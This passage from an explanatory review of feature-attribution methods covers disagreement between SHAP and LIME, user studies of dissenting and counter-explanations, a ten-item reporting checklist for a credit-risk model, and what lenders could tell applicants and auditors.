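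Linearity doesn't explain the whole gain in agreement. When Schwarzschild and colleagues made other networks similarly linear by penalizing large weights, agreement barely improved. Training for agreement may also change the slopes that the methods measure without making the model's decisions much simpler. Since retraining can hide a feature from several methods at once, an auditor should not be reassured by high agreement in such a model. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test whether people make better judgments with these models.

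*EXAGREE* selects a model instead of training one for agreement. From a set of models with similar accuracy, it picks the one whose explanations score best on a combined measure of faithfulness and plausibility to a stakeholder. Combining the two is a weakness because plausibility can raise the score of a less faithful explanation. Choosing or training a new model also doesn't help people already refused under the old one.

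### Showing people the disagreement

The most relevant experiment is in *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023). Its 178 participants judged whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. Everyone saw the same predictions from a model that was wrong about eight of them. One group also saw the words that LIME highlighted in support of each prediction. Another group saw those words plus the opposite prediction from a second model, with the words highlighted in support of it.

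People who saw both sides followed the first model's mistakes significantly less often than people who saw one explanation, and less often than people who saw only the first model's words for and against the prediction. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, so people may also have rejected some correct predictions.

Reingold and colleagues showed people a conflict between two models, not between two attributions for one prediction. No group saw the second model's prediction without its highlighted words, so the warning that another model disagreed may explain the result by itself. Krishna and colleagues did show people conflicting attributions for one prediction, and many chose the method they knew or the result that matched their intuition. A lender that simply printed the SHAP and LIME lists side by side could expect the same response.

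*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which argue against an AI's recommendation. Showing them only when a user's trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 percent and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8 to 20 percent. Showing them every time helped less, and in one setting was worse than never showing them to users with high trust. For written explanations from language models, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that giving arguments both for and against an answer helped people avoid trusting wrong answers, including people who could not solve the problem themselves.

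These results support showing a doctor or loan officer a conflict that could change the decision, but they give little reason to show every difference in feature rank.

### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone who publishes or relies on attributions should report ten things. The right-hand column summarizes their example of a credit-risk model.

| | What to report | Example |
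|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model, its training data and the output explained | Boosted trees, probability of default |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any rescaling for display | 14 columns of a table |
| 3 | The baseline | 1,000 training records |
| 4 | The value function, or how the method alters inputs | Marginal SHAP |
| 5 | The path or sampling scheme | Exact Tree SHAP |
| 6 | Mathematical properties the method has and lacks | Completeness and six others |
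| 7 | Sample sizes, random seeds and uncertainty | No sampling error |
| 8 | The result of a randomization check | Passed |
| 9 | A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10 | Known weaknesses that apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The list would have exposed most of the mismatched settings that cause conflicts between methods. But a report can easily look complete when it isn't. The example includes no measure of stability, although the ninth item requires one. It also gives the sampling error as zero, which is true of Tree SHAP's calculation, but the baseline depends on which 1,000 records were chosen, and another 1,000 could give different scores.

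The checklist also has no item for what decision the reader will make with the explanation, or for which other explanations the analyst computed and left out. Both matter for high-stakes decisions. The checklist is Sarpong and Commey's proposal, not an agreed standard.

### What to tell the applicant and the auditor

An applicant doesn't need to know the infidelity score. A minimal honest report would give the main reasons in plain words, the comparison behind them, any other reasonable comparison that changes the main reason, and a change that the lender has checked would alter the result. For the invented scorecard, it could read:

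> Your application scored 182 points and needed 200. Compared with people who narrowly passed, you lost 15 points for late payments and 12 for your use of credit limits. Compared with all applicants, you lost more points for your use of credit limits than for anything else. With 18 more points for use of credit limits and nothing else changed, you would have passed. If any of these records are wrong, you can ask us to correct them and score your application again.

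The lender would also have to translate "18 more points" into an amount of debt, and check that this amount is realistic.

An auditor needs enough information to repeat the calculation and look for a different answer: the ten items, the unscaled scores, the results of repeated runs, and every method and baseline that the lender tried. The auditor also needs the exact version of the model that made the decision, permission to query it, and realistic records to use as baselines. If retraining changes the leading reason, the report should include that change, because the next version of the model may treat the same applicant differently.

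### When to give no attribution

A bad explanation can be worse than none. In experiments with 1,150 participants, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested whether explanations helped people predict an image classifier's decisions. Participants who saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image, but contained no information about the classifier, predicted its decisions less accurately than those who saw no explanation.

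An analyst should withhold an attribution if it fails a randomization check, if its leading features still change from run to run at the largest practical sample size, or if nobody can say what the baseline represents. If the only problem is that two features are tied, or that their effect comes from an interaction, the analyst can report them together. If the user wants to know what would happen after a change, the analyst should query the model directly and report that result instead of the attribution.

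A US lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if it withholds an attribution. If it can't establish those reasons for its model, it should use a model for which it can, such as one that people can read directly.
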